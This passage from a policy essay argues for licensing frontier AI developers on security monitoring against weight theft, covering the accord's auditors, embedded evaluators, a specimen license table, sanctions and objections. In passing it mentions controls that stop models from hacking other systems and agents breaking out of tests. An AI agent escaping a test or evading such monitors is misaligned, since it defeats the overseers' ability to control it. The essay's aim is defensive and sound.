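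Under the accord quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the outside auditor assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". These controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models and keep them from hacking other systems. An auditor would therefore have reason to ask whether a developer notices its own agents breaking out of a test, which is part of detecting unauthorized access. The accord does not require the auditor to ask whether the developer would notice a spy or a dishonest engineer.

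The AI accord's signatories met administration officials on December 3 and set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is supposed to have an outside auditor and an in-house team overseeing the safety of its models by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both comply while undergoing very different audits. These commitments are not binding, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a light approach that the president called corporate "self-policing".

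In September Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator to test models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The list does not include intrusion monitoring. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. There are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. METR has broader access to Anthropic's safety practices and incidents, which might let it examine security alerts. However, Anthropic asks evaluators for expertise in model capabilities, and recognizing a stolen credential takes different training. Sam Altman has said that OpenAI will give outside evaluators similar access, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

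Independence is another problem. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, though it wants pooled or government funding in the long term. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* adds that Accenture has a partnership to sell Anthropic's AI to businesses and offers a security product that runs on Claude. More than 100 researchers signed a letter, described by The Straits Times, calling for evaluators to have no other significant business with frontier developers, a condition Accenture would not meet. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, although critics have questioned its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors.

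The proposed revision of the FRONTIER Act would add mandatory audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, as Lau and colleagues report. Auditors could do that work without looking at any intrusion alerts. State measures on outside auditing, such as Illinois' SB 315 and California's auditor registry, also raise the question of what an audit must cover. A registry can establish who is qualified to audit, but someone still has to specify what the auditor examines. If an auditor checks a developer only against its own safety framework, the audit will cover intrusion monitoring only as far as the framework does.

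Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and nineteen other organizations told Senate leaders in September that audits must be mandatory and independent, because voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". For these audits to cover detection, legislators would also have to specify that the auditor must test security monitoring.

### A specimen license condition

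The following condition is a hypothetical example. It combines duties from RAND's security levels, the European Code of Practice and SP 800-53 with reporting deadlines like those for nuclear plants. The numbers are starting points that a regulator would have to adjust.

| Duty | Evidence | Test | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register every copy of the weights and record every read | Register, storage logs, hourly hashes sent to the regulator | Check 300 random reads; search servers for unregistered copies | Repair within 30 days, then daily fines |
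| Keep logs where cluster administrators can't change them | List of accounts on the log collector | Try to delete an entry; disconnect a machine and wait for the alert | Repair within 14 days, then daily fines |
| Make copying the compressed weights unnoticed take at least 60 days | Gateway settings, alarm thresholds, traffic totals | Send out a dummy file just below the alarm threshold | Lower egress limit, set by the regulator |
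| Keep staff able to stop a transfer at any hour | Rosters and response times | Two unannounced test thefts a month, some at night or on holidays | More tests at the developer's expense; no new large training run until it passes |
| Give each person and each AI agent's run a separate credential | Account records | Trace 50 actions to a person or task | Suspension of the shared accounts |
| Report partial access within four hours and access to weights within one | Incident records | Reinvestigate a sample of closed alerts | Fines for unread alerts or concealment, but not for a prompt report |

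An inspector could carry out every test in the table without knowing whether a real intruder is present. The developer would violate the license if it failed to monitor for unauthorized access, even if none occurred. If a capable state stole the weights despite working controls and a prompt response, the developer would keep its license, though the regulator could order it to fix the vulnerability.

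### Sanctions that a regulator would use

A regulator that can only revoke a license will probably tolerate most violations. Leaving 100,000 accelerators idle costs $4.8 million a day, assuming a price of $2 per accelerator per hour, and an official who stops a training run over a late log review can expect complaints from investors and members of Congress. Developers know this, so they may not take the threat of revocation seriously.

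Stopping the run may also do little for security, because a thief can still copy the existing checkpoints. A regulator could instead work through these steps:

1. Order a repair by a fixed date.
2. Run more tests and charge the developer for them.
3. Fine the developer for each day the fault remains.
4. Lower the egress limit, or freeze all copying out of the checkpoint store.
5. Forbid new large training runs.
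6. Suspend the current run, and finally revoke the license.

A regulator should be able to skip enforcement steps when the danger is immediate. If an intruder is copying weights, the regulator should order a freeze before discussing fines. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a graded system of this kind. It rates inspection findings from green to red, inspects plants more as their findings get worse, and can, as a last step, forbid a plant to operate.

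The expected cost of the fines has to exceed what a developer saves by breaking the rule. Suppose a developer saves $5 million a year by leaving its night shift empty and has a 50 percent chance of getting caught. A single $1 million fine has an expected cost of $500,000, so breaking the rule is profitable. If the fine is $1 million a day for 30 days, the expected cost is $15 million, and hiring the night shift is cheaper.

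Anthropic proposes penalties that grow with repeated violations and with a company's worldwide revenue. It would impose civil penalties for missing evaluations, frameworks and incident reports, but not for a weak security program. The violations that would let an agency block further models concern evaluations and catastrophic risk. A developer that honestly described poor monitoring might avoid punishment. Adding weak security programs to both lists of violations would fix that.

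### Objections to licensing detection

The most common complaint about mandatory controls is that companies comply on paper without improving their security. The record of defense contractors partly supports this. Contractors with sensitive data had to meet the NIST SP 800-171 security standard by the end of 2017, but in 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the contractors it examined did not consistently apply the required controls. Some had failed to enforce strong passwords or multifactor authentication. The Pentagon had largely relied on contractors to assess themselves. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) adds outside assessors, but it is too new to show whether thefts have fallen.

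Utilities face regular audits, and FERC's staff has repeatedly found that most of the procedures it examined met the mandatory standards. There are serious exceptions, such as the utility that NERC fined $10 million in 2019 for 127 violations, many of them long-lasting. Compliance still looks better among utilities than among defense contractors that assessed themselves, which suggests that outside checks help get controls installed, although the two industries differ in many other ways. Neither record shows that the rules reduced successful intrusions. Showing that would require comparing similar companies with and without the rules and counting intrusions, which victims often miss. Because the effect on theft is uncertain, there is good reason to base a license on test thefts, which directly measure how a company responds.

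A passing grade can also create false confidence. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project warned that Dario Amodei's legislative proposals could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", Common Dreams reports. They were writing about judging how dangerous a model is, which is harder than judging whether staff stopped a transfer. A regulator can still avoid part of the problem by publishing how many tests it ran and the limits of those tests, and by never calling a developer "secure" without qualification.

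The fixed costs would burden small developers most. Staffing one analyst position around the clock takes about five people, or perhaps $1 million a year. That is 0.1 percent of a $1 billion research budget but 5 percent of a $20 million one. Anthropic's framework would apply only to developers whose models need more than 10²⁵ operations to train and that either have over $500 million in annual AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This would exempt nearly every startup, including a small company with an unusually dangerous model. Such a company could rent a monitored cluster from a larger provider and share the cost of round-the-clock staffing. The regulator should hold both companies responsible, so that neither can assume the other is reading the alerts.

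Technical rules become outdated quickly. A requirement to install a specific monitoring card could be obsolete before the next training run, which is another reason to set a minimum copying time instead. Test methods need revising more often than the duties, so the regulator should be able to change them without new legislation. Anthropic suggests that an agency review which developers the rules cover at least once a year, and the agency could review the tests at the same time.

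Government may struggle to hire people who can do this work. Anthropic concedes that a mature group of independent evaluators doesn't exist yet, and few agencies can match the salaries at AI companies. The shortage is probably less severe for security than for alignment, because CISA already has red teams and many private companies specialize in testing networks. A small government staff could license private testers and choose their methods. If developers picked their own testers, they would tend to choose lenient ones. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers. A common industry fund could pay the testers so that none depended on pleasing one client.

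The hardest objection to answer is that if licensed American clusters become difficult to breach, attackers will turn to a foreign data center that holds the same weights or a contractor with weaker monitoring. The license can address both by letting the developer send weights only to sites and suppliers that accept the same duties and tests. A developer might respond by moving its training abroad, but it would still need advanced chips, and the United States controls many of their exports. Lau and colleagues report that on November 16 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on Chinese developers' rental of restricted chips through overseas data centers. That rule concerns access to the chips rather than model security, but it shows that export law can reach computing abroad.

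A national license can't protect a foreign company's weights, and a thief may settle for a slightly weaker model from a developer the license doesn't cover. The license therefore helps more the further ahead the licensed developers are. If their best models are a year ahead of anything a thief could steal elsewhere, protecting them denies the thief that lead. If an unlicensed developer has an equally capable model with weaker defenses, the license mainly shifts theft to that developer until other governments adopt similar conditions.
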